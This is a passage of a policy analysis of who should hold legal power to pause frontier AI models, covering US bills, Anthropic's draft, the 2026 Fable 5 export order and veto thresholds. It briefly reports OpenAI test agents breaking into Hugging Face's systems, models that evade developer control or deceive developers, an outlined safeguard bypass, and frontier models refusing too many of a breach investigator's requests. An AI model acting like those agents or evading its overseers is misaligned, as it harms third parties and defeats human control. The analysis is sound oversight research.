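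The bill may also fail to reach unreleased models. It covers a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous year. Read strictly, a model still in testing meets neither condition. Homeland Security must update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, so it could fix this by rule, but only Congress could change the testing exclusion.

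The FRONTIER Act handles tests more carefully. A developer must report any loss of control, whether or not it began in a test. It must also report a model's deception of its developer, unless the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". Lieu could adopt that wording and still leave companies free to run aggressive tests.

Passing both bills would create another conflict. The FRONTIER Act bars federal officials from using any other law to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to section 8. Lieu's bill does not refer to it. A developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was really about future risk and therefore unenforceable. The government would answer that it was responding to a past incident. This dispute would give the developer a reason to litigate during an emergency.

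Lieu plans to push for his bill in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. AP reports that some lawmakers also want companies to preserve a kill switch, so another bill could keep the requirement for a working control even if Congress does not adopt Lieu's emergency power.

### The unfinished Senate draft

Thune, the Senate majority leader, has worked with Cruz and Klobuchar on a bill whose text is not public. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. It would also block states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

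Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and that a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. How much power the government would have was still under discussion. When a court gets involved could matter more than any other detail. If the government can block a release first, the model stays off the market while the company sues, but if the government must first persuade a judge, the company can release the model while the case is pending.

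This power, like a licence required only at release, would let a company train the model and use it internally. Unless the final text defines "reasonable" precautions, a developer could respond to an emergency with a long dispute over what other careful companies do.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stopped by late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. In October Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had come close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power".

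An injunction is an order, normally from a court, to do or stop doing something. A continuing power to issue such orders would probably let Commerce keep a model restricted, or impose new restrictions, without making a fresh case each time. This suits a lasting danger, such as a model's ability to design a weapon, but it would also let the department extend a stop after the original evidence had weakened. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day renewals are a compromise between these two concerns, although Anthropic would prefer a judge to decide.

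The draft's prospects also depend on President Trump, who said in September that the government already had adequate powers. Cruz told WFTV in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

### Why Anthropic wants a judge to decide

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not stop a model without asking a judge of the federal district court in Washington, even if it was sure of the danger, according to Business Today's summary of Politico's account of the leaked text. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department. The draft would also prohibit any other federal agency or officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use.

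Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the design after the leak in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted a court to guard against abuse by applying a "meaningful standard". He also wanted the court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

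Anthropic has reason to distrust officials with discretion. In February 2026 the Defense Department announced it would label the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. However, Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that an appeals court upheld a separate designation, which lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

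The California ruling is good evidence that judges can resist the executive when it invokes national security. It is weaker evidence for requiring a judge's consent beforehand, because the court reviewed a decision the government had already made. Review after the fact would also have protected Anthropic, although more slowly than prior consent. The ruling came more than five months after the announcement, and the June export controls on the company's models lasted only 18 days, too short for most lawsuits to finish.

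The comparison with workplace safety supports both Cimino and his critics. When a workplace poses an immediate danger of death, the labour secretary must ask a federal court for an order, as Commerce would. The court can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer, but for no more than five days. Mowshowitz regards this as effectively stopping first and arguing later, and wants the same for AI. He adds that mistakes with frontier models may be irreversible for society, which is rarely true of a dangerous factory.

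A judge can act fast only if the law allows a temporary order based on incomplete evidence. If Commerce had to prove its full case first, the model could run for weeks during the dispute. Cimino acknowledged the complaint that the draft places too high a burden of proof on the department and said Anthropic was open to discussing it.

The evaluator could be another weak point. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Mowshowitz warns that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company. Cimino describes the court request as "backed by" an evaluator's assessment. If the law required this assessment, a lenient evaluator could block a stop before any judge saw the case. Anthropic is considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator.

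The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. It covers only threats from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Whether it would depends on how far the ban on action by other officials extends. If the ban covered export controls, the government would lose the one binding tool it used in 2026. Cimino said the draft does not replace export controls or other national security powers. If the final text made that clear, Hashim's criticism would apply mainly to state laws and improvised federal action.

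Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He also gave the best argument for the weaker version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit an emergency shutdown power, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it. Bullock nevertheless thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act, because political support for safety had grown since July.

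Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said in October it would revise the draft. Cimino promised clearer wording on the role of the states, including their power to regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He did not offer to let Commerce act without a judge.

### What a judge adds and what a judge costs

Requiring a judge's consent reduces wrongful stops and increases missed ones. Suppose the commerce secretary would stop 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones that seem dangerous, and that a judge reviewing each case has the same error rates, independently of the secretary. If both had to agree, the government would stop 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the dangerous models and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmless ones.

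If one alarm in ten is real, 1,000 alarms would involve 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. Adding the judge would let 16 more dangerous models through and prevent 144 wrongful stops, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does less harm than nine wrongful stops. If a missed model causes $1 billion in damage, the bills' minimum, the judge is worth adding when a wrongful stop costs more than about $111 million. Suspending a flagship model for several weeks could cost more than that. A disaster that killed thousands of people would do far more harm, and would favour letting the secretary act alone.

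These percentages are invented, and a judge who defers to the government's experts would prevent fewer wrongful stops than the example assumes. But the calculation shows why people who agree on the danger can still disagree about the role of judges. Those who fear a vindictive administration expect many false alarms, while others give much more weight to each miss because they fear an irreversible catastrophe.

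A bill could combine speed with independent review by letting the secretary stop a model at once and ending the order after a week or two unless a judge confirmed it. A wrongful order would then last days instead of months, and the government would not have to win its case while the model was running. The FRONTIER Act delays judicial review too long to achieve this. Lieu's bill allows early review but leaves the company to seek it, and Anthropic's draft requires a judge to act before the model is stopped. The combined design could still fail if the judge had too little time to understand the evidence, so the court would need technical advisers whom neither side employs.

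Judicial confirmation would not help if officials never asked for a stop. The FRONTIER Act, Lieu's bill and Anthropic's draft each let one department decide whether to ask, and a department under political pressure can block a pause by doing nothing. Workplace safety law partly remedies this problem. If the labour secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an emergency order, workers at risk can ask a court to compel the secretary to seek one. An AI statute could give a similar right to state attorneys general or to the evaluator that reported the danger.

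According to Mowshowitz, eight states are already trying another route to the courts by suing OpenAI. They want a judge to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. A court that granted the request could halt the testing without the consent of Commerce, Congress or the president. The states would need a valid claim under existing law and a judge willing to supervise a technical order for as long as it lasts.

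## What happened when AI systems and other technologies were stopped

The arguments over who should be able to order a pause depend on who notices a danger first, who acts on it in time and how often they are wrong. The stops of 2026 provide some evidence. The best documented is the Commerce Department's June directive against two Anthropic models, because both sides later explained their actions in public. Officials acted about a day after a warning.

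### The June directive day by day

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

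- **Thursday 11 June:** Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- **Friday 12 June, 1 p.m.:** Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account. Amodei argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow.
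- **Friday, 5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees.
- **Friday, about 10 p.m.:** Users worldwide lost access to Fable 5, because Anthropic could not check their nationality in real time.
- **Friday 26 June:** Commerce allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again.
- **Tuesday 30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
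- **Wednesday 1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The government can therefore stop a released model quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. But the public had already been able to use Fable 5 for three days, and the warning came from another company. Anthropic says the government had helped test the safeguards before launch.

### Whether the alarm was real

Officials feared that the bypass gave the public hacking abilities meant only for Mythos 5's users. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a White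 House official said that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

Officials may also have been motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass.

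In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said that withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

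The public evidence favours Anthropic on the bypass. If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but officials have published nothing that contradicts it. The comparison does not address the suspicion about China, which outsiders cannot assess.

Even so, Amodei may have been wrong to keep the model online. Officials could not check his argument by Friday evening, and voluntarily withdrawing the model for a few days might have avoided an 18-day order. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no real bypass but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He also thought the White House needs the power to demand a withdrawal when it has a good reason, and should get some deference in an emergency.

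### What it took to lift the order

According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Officials eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to major new models and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

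The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The safety gain is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the model that officials withdrew was already well protected.

The order's scope also caused problems. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that export controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault, because they were foreign nationals. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Commerce's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but the order was two weeks old by then.

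The shutdown also hurt customers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of parliament said UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued the US government over what it called "existential" harm.

In his final letter, quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

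### How Commerce made the decision

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export licence for a particular product. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, answered questions about the directive at a House hearing on 14 July. He said it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon and said it was based on "our evaluation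 of the risks". Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Kessler's answers leave it unclear who judged the danger. Officials speaking to reporters had cited the National Security Agency, while Kessler cited CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later praised the safeguards. The two bodies may have examined different questions, but neither has published an assessment from before the order.

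The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein considered it plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export-control statute sets for emerging technologies. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later introduced bills with emergency stop powers.

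Five Democratic senators made a broader complaint on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might have been real but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They argued that customers will turn to Chinese models if the government can withdraw American ones without notice. They pointed out that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the directive, though this reflects investors' expectations and does not show that customers switched.

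The administration defended the order as a last resort after hours of trying to persuade Anthropic. A Commerce spokesman stressed how quickly the department had worked to restore access. Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

Urgency was a good reason to skip an interagency review on the first day, since asking three other departments to approve the order could have kept the model online over the weekend. But once the model was offline, other departments could have checked the evidence over the next 18 days, so urgency was no longer a good reason to skip the review.

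### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, the White House's cyber and science offices asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reports that Altman told staff officials would approve access "customer by customer".

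OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

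| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Form of the stop** | Binding order | Request |
| **Timing** | Three days after release | Before release |
| **Effect on users** | Everyone lost access | Most customers waited |
| **Time until general release** | 19 days | 13 days |
| **Result** | A new classifier and promises to cooperate | "Many changes", according to Altman |

The GPT-5.6 delay is the closest of the 2026 cases to a preventive pause on release. It caused less disruption than the directive because nobody relied on the model for their work yet.

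It is unknown whether the delay prevented any harm. The changes may have closed a dangerous gap or only satisfied nervous officials, and the public would have seen the same two-week delay in the model's release either way. In August, the five senators were still asking what legal authority supports such changes and how the administration records them.

The earlier order also gave the request some of its weight. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler later reminded companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a similar request from an agency that could not compel them.

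### Detection and authority in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team and software agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

OpenAI had an earlier clue in May, unauthorised traffic that it did not understand until July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The company had the data and the authority to halt the tests, but because it did not understand the traffic, it saw no reason to. Hugging Face understood much less about the agents, but it could see an intruder and had full authority over its own servers. It could not halt the tests that had produced the attack.

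This incident weakens the argument that developers should decide because they learn of dangers first. OpenAI saw the first sign, but an outside company stopped the intrusion. A government agency that relied on OpenAI's reports would have done no better in May, because OpenAI could not report what it had not recognised. An evaluator with access to the traffic logs might have done better if it had known what to look for.

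The incident is also the best evidence from 2026 that warning signs can appear early enough for a preventive pause, since the first sign came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that halted tests whenever agents produced unexplained traffic might have prevented the attack, although it would also have halted tests over harmless faults. Nobody has published how often such traffic turns out to be harmless, so it is unclear how often the rule would halt tests unnecessarily.

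According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to investigate the breach because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. Safeguards that make a model safer to release can also hinder people trying to stop an attack.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2019, aviation regulators also had to decide whether to stop a product before they understood what was wrong with it. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air had crashed in October 2018, and the type had stayed in service. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019.

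China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The European regulator and several others followed on 12 March. Perez notes that the FAA, which acted on 13 March, was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. Boeing, which knew the design best, publicly recommended suspending the worldwide fleet that day.

Boeing and the FAA, which had certified the design, knew the most about the 737 MAX but were the last to act. This is the reverse of what we would expect if inside knowledge led to earlier action. They also had the most to lose by admitting a mistake. Regulators elsewhere knew less, but acted sooner because a new aircraft had crashed twice within five months.

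The regulators that acted early could do so without anyone else's consent because each controlled its own airspace. Neither the FAA nor Boeing could block a grounding in China. An AI regulator outside the United States has less power, because it can keep a model off its own market but cannot stop an American company from training it or using it internally.

The 737 MAX case is weak evidence of how often early stops are mistakes. The regulators who moved first look wise because the aircraft did have a serious design fault, in flight-control software that relied on a sensor. A two-day grounding over a false alarm would have drawn little attention. The 737 MAX was also grounded after 346 deaths, whereas a preventive AI pause is meant to come before the first disaster.

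The way the grounding ended is a better model for AI. The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. It let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, but required specified corrections to each aircraft first, including new software, so Boeing and the airlines knew what they had to do. Anthropic had no such list of corrections in June, when the condition for restoring its models shifted from a near-impossible guarantee to a targeted fix.

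### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Famous cases may be unusual, so Perez examined a larger set from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident independently. They first removed 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance and decided the hardest cases himself.

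Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product afterwards does not qualify. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop.

The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

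| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A cloud provider or other platform | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Private organisations made more of the 241 stops than any other group, but agencies and courts together made 99. This is some evidence against giving one body the sole power to stop AI. If any one of these groups had held that power alone, most of the stops would have depended on it noticing a problem that somebody else caught.

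Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 cases where nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but nobody was in a position to do it. Perez attributes 506 of those to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. He found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle.

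According to these figures, a stop was available in about 580 incidents, and somebody used it in roughly 41% of them. New legal powers would not help with the other 59%, where nobody used the power they already had.

The balance between law and technology varies with the kind of system. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. This appears to support requiring developers to build working shutdown controls, but the cases are weak evidence about frontier models because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

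### How far the incident figures can be trusted

The database contains only reported incidents. It misses cases where a company quietly halts a dangerous test, so the true share of dangerous systems that someone stops could be well above 20%. Many of the incidents also involve deepfakes, misinformation and biased software, which have little in common with a model that could help make a weapon.

The classification is uncertain too. The two models' classifications matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents where the classifications matched, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five.

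The finding that almost nothing stopped these systems is fairly robust, because resolving the doubtful cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. The finding about missing legal authority is less robust. Perez treated harmful content spread through online platforms as a legal gap because there was no duty to remove it. Someone could reasonably call it a technical gap, because software cannot reliably screen such content in advance. If 190 of the 506 legal cases changed category, there would be as many technical gaps as legal ones.

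The study draws on a database of harms and near harms from AI systems already in use. It can show that people often fail to stop a system that is causing harm, which is a reason to decide in advance who must act. But even a perfect version of the study could not show whether pausing a model's training prevents disasters, or who would be best at recognising a dangerous model before it causes harm.

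### The record that would settle the dispute

Choosing who should hold the power to stop AI systems requires knowing how often firms, licensing authorities and legislatures would each let a dangerous model continue, and how often each would stop a safe one. A list of past stops is not enough to estimate these rates because it omits the warnings that people dismissed. That would take a record of every serious warning, including those that led to nothing.

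For each warning, it would need to contain:

- the date of the first sign, who saw it, and when someone with the power to stop the model learned of it;
- what each person who could have acted decided, and on what evidence;
- how long any stop lasted, what it cost users, and what condition ended it;
- what independent testers later concluded about the danger.

Reviewing a stop afterwards is easier in AI than in aviation, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and its safeguards, whereas investigators cannot fly a crashed aircraft again. Independent testers could repeat Amazon's technique on the June version of Fable 5, try the same tasks on other models available at the time, and publish the result. That would largely settle whether the bypass justified the order. The testers would need to do this without knowing which models officials had stopped, so that the decision did not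 influence their judgement.

Missed dangers are harder to count, because the testers would also have to examine a sample of models that nobody had stopped, including some that companies used only internally. Developers would have to give the testers access to those models, and a law might have to require it.

The data would still accumulate slowly because there are few frontier developers. Suppose testers identified ten dangerous models and found that officials had stopped eight of them. The officials' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Regulators could learn faster from drills, in which testers plant a known fault in a model and measure how long the developer, an evaluator and an agency each take to find it and order a halt.

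## How overrides and supermajority thresholds work

Five experts who disagree about whether to stop a model will stop it if one vote is enough, and leave it running if the law requires all five. A body's voting rule can therefore matter as much as its members' judgement, whether the body is Congress, a commission inside an agency, or a group of states that jointly control AI chips.

The political scientist George Tsebelis, who built a general theory of such rules, calls a veto point a "veto player" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Veto players can replace the existing policy only with an alternative they all prefer to it. Tsebelis calls the set of these alternatives the "winset". Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because one more player must prefer each alternative to the existing policy.

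Suppose the House, the Senate and the president are bargaining over how long to pause large training runs, and no pause is in force. The House's ideal pause is six months, the Senate's is four and the president's is one. Each prefers whatever length is closest to its ideal. The president will accept anything under two months, because two months is as far from one month as no pause at all. The Senate will accept anything under eight months and the House anything under twelve, so all three can agree only on a pause of less than two months.

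Adding a fourth veto player who wants a three-month pause doesn't change the outcome, because that player accepts any pause shorter than six months. Tsebelis says the others "absorb" a player whose position lies between theirs. But if the fourth player wants no pause, there is no pause that all four prefer to the existing policy, so training continues.

When the House, the Senate and the president all want to shorten an existing twelve-month pause, they might be able to agree on almost any shorter length. A fourth veto player who most wants ten months would accept only lengths between eight and twelve, so the pause would last more than eight months. A player who wants the full twelve could block any change. Adding veto players therefore makes an existing pause harder to shorten, just as it makes a new one harder to impose.

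Tsebelis does not treat stable policy as good or bad in itself. Supporters of a pause have reason to oppose new veto points before a pause is adopted and to welcome them afterwards, while developers have the opposite interest.

The order of moves also matters, because Congress writes the bill and the president can only accept or refuse it. In the first example, Congress can offer a pause of just under two months, and the president will sign it despite preferring one month.

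A higher voting threshold also shrinks the winset, the set of changes that can pass, because a change can win a majority but fall short of two thirds. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to step in when legislators cannot agree on a change. The Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic in June fits that pattern.

### The votes a pause bill would need in 2027

A pause bill needs a majority in the House. In the Senate it usually needs 60 votes for cloture, the step that ends debate, before a simple majority can pass it. Overriding a presidential veto requires two thirds of those voting in each chamber.

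Democrats will have 260 House seats after winning a recount in Minnesota, and two Louisiana races go to runoffs on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). They will also have 56 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

| Step | Votes needed at full attendance | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
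|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both runoffs, they will need 28 Republican votes in the House instead of 30. The table counts every Democrat as a vote for a pause, which is optimistic.

A majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote requirement, but this would achieve little if the president opposed a pause, because supporters would still need 67 votes to override a veto. The requirement would matter more if the president supported a pause. Tsebelis uses the requirement to explain political scientist David Mayhew's finding that Congress passes about as many major laws when the parties share power as when one party controls Congress and the presidency. The minority party almost always has enough senators to block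 a bill, so major laws usually need some of its votes in either case.

Absences affect the two Senate thresholds differently. Cloture takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators vote, while an override takes two thirds of those voting. If ten senators are absent, each requires 60 of the remaining 90. Opponents of a pause therefore help to block cloture even when they are absent, but must vote to help sustain a veto.

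A large majority for a bill does not guarantee an override. In December 2025 Trump vetoed bills for a water pipeline in Colorado and a change to tribal land in the Everglades, although both had passed Congress unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*. The pipeline bill got 248 of the 285 votes it needed in the House, as Barron (2026) reports in *House Fails to Override Trump Vetoes of Colo., Fla. Projects*. Only 24 Republicans voted to override the Everglades veto. The party preferred to avoid a fight with the president in an election year over bills of little national significance, according to Denver7's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado*.

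These votes count against Tsebelis's expectation that Congress could probably override a veto of a bipartisan bill. They also suggest that a pause bill would get less support in an override vote than in its first vote.

An override would probably be harder in the Senate than in the House. In the House, 35 Republicans voted to override the pipeline veto, and the same number would be enough in 2027 if every Democrat joined them. But when the Senate voted in June 2026 to end the war with Iran against Trump's wishes, only four Republicans supported the measure, according to East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026). Four Republican votes would be just enough for cloture in the new Senate, but seven short of an override.

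Presidents have vetoed 2,597 bills since 1789, and Congress has overridden 112 of those vetoes, or about 4%. The rate is 7% excluding pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. In a pocket veto, the president lets a bill die by not signing it after Congress has adjourned.

The override rate varies widely, even among presidents who faced a Congress controlled by the other party. Democratic Congresses overrode 12 of Gerald Ford's 48 regular vetoes but only one of George H. W. Bush's 29. These figures understate the veto's effect because they omit bills that Congress weakened or abandoned after a president threatened to veto them.

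Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, that of the annual defence bill. A president must accept or reject a whole bill, so supporters of a pause could attach it to one that both parties consider essential. This would make a veto politically riskier for the president, although opponents could refuse to pass the larger bill until its sponsors removed the pause.

### Ending a pause by approval or disapproval

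Congress could also retain some control over the length of a pause that an agency starts. Under an approval law, the pause would end on a fixed date unless Congress passed a resolution to continue it, while under a disapproval law it would continue unless Congress passed a resolution to end it. Either resolution would need the president's signature or a veto override, so the president's position matters as much as the default.

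| | President supports the pause | President opposes the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval law** | Majorities in both chambers can continue it | It takes two thirds of both chambers to continue it |
| **Disapproval law** | It takes two thirds of both chambers to end it | Majorities in both chambers can end it |

A majority in the Senate would mean 60 votes in practice, unless the statute limited debate on the resolution.

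The agency would usually answer to the president, so the president would probably support any pause it ordered. Under a disapproval law, a president who supported the pause could keep it going with the backing of only 34 senators or 146 House members. Under an approval law, the president would need a majority in each chamber. A disapproval law therefore makes a pause much easier to prolong, whether or not it is justified. Under either law, a president who turned against the pause could tell the agency to lift it.

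Congress once had an easier way to overturn executive decisions. Many statutes contained a "legislative veto", which let one or both chambers do so without involving the president. Immigration law let either chamber overturn the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation, as the House did in the case of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore legislation, which must pass both chambers and go to the president. A resolution disapproving a pause must do the same, and a president who supports the pause can veto it.

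In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end a national emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell 38 votes short of the two thirds needed to override him, and the emergency continued.

In June 2026 Congress tried to halt the Iran war without risking a presidential veto. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, provides for Congress to end military action by a resolution that does not go to the president. The Senate passed one 50 to 48 after the House did, the first time both chambers had used this power, according to Khaleej Times' *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026). Its House sponsor, Gregory Meeks, called it binding. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution expected the executive branch to ignore it and was unsure who could sue to enforce it, according to The Standard's *Congress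 backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?*.

Legal experts consider the question unsettled, although *Chadha* favours the president. Supporters of the resolution can at least argue that the Constitution gives Congress the power to authorise war. Congress would have a weaker case with an AI pause, because it regulates companies through ordinary legislation, which has to go to the president.

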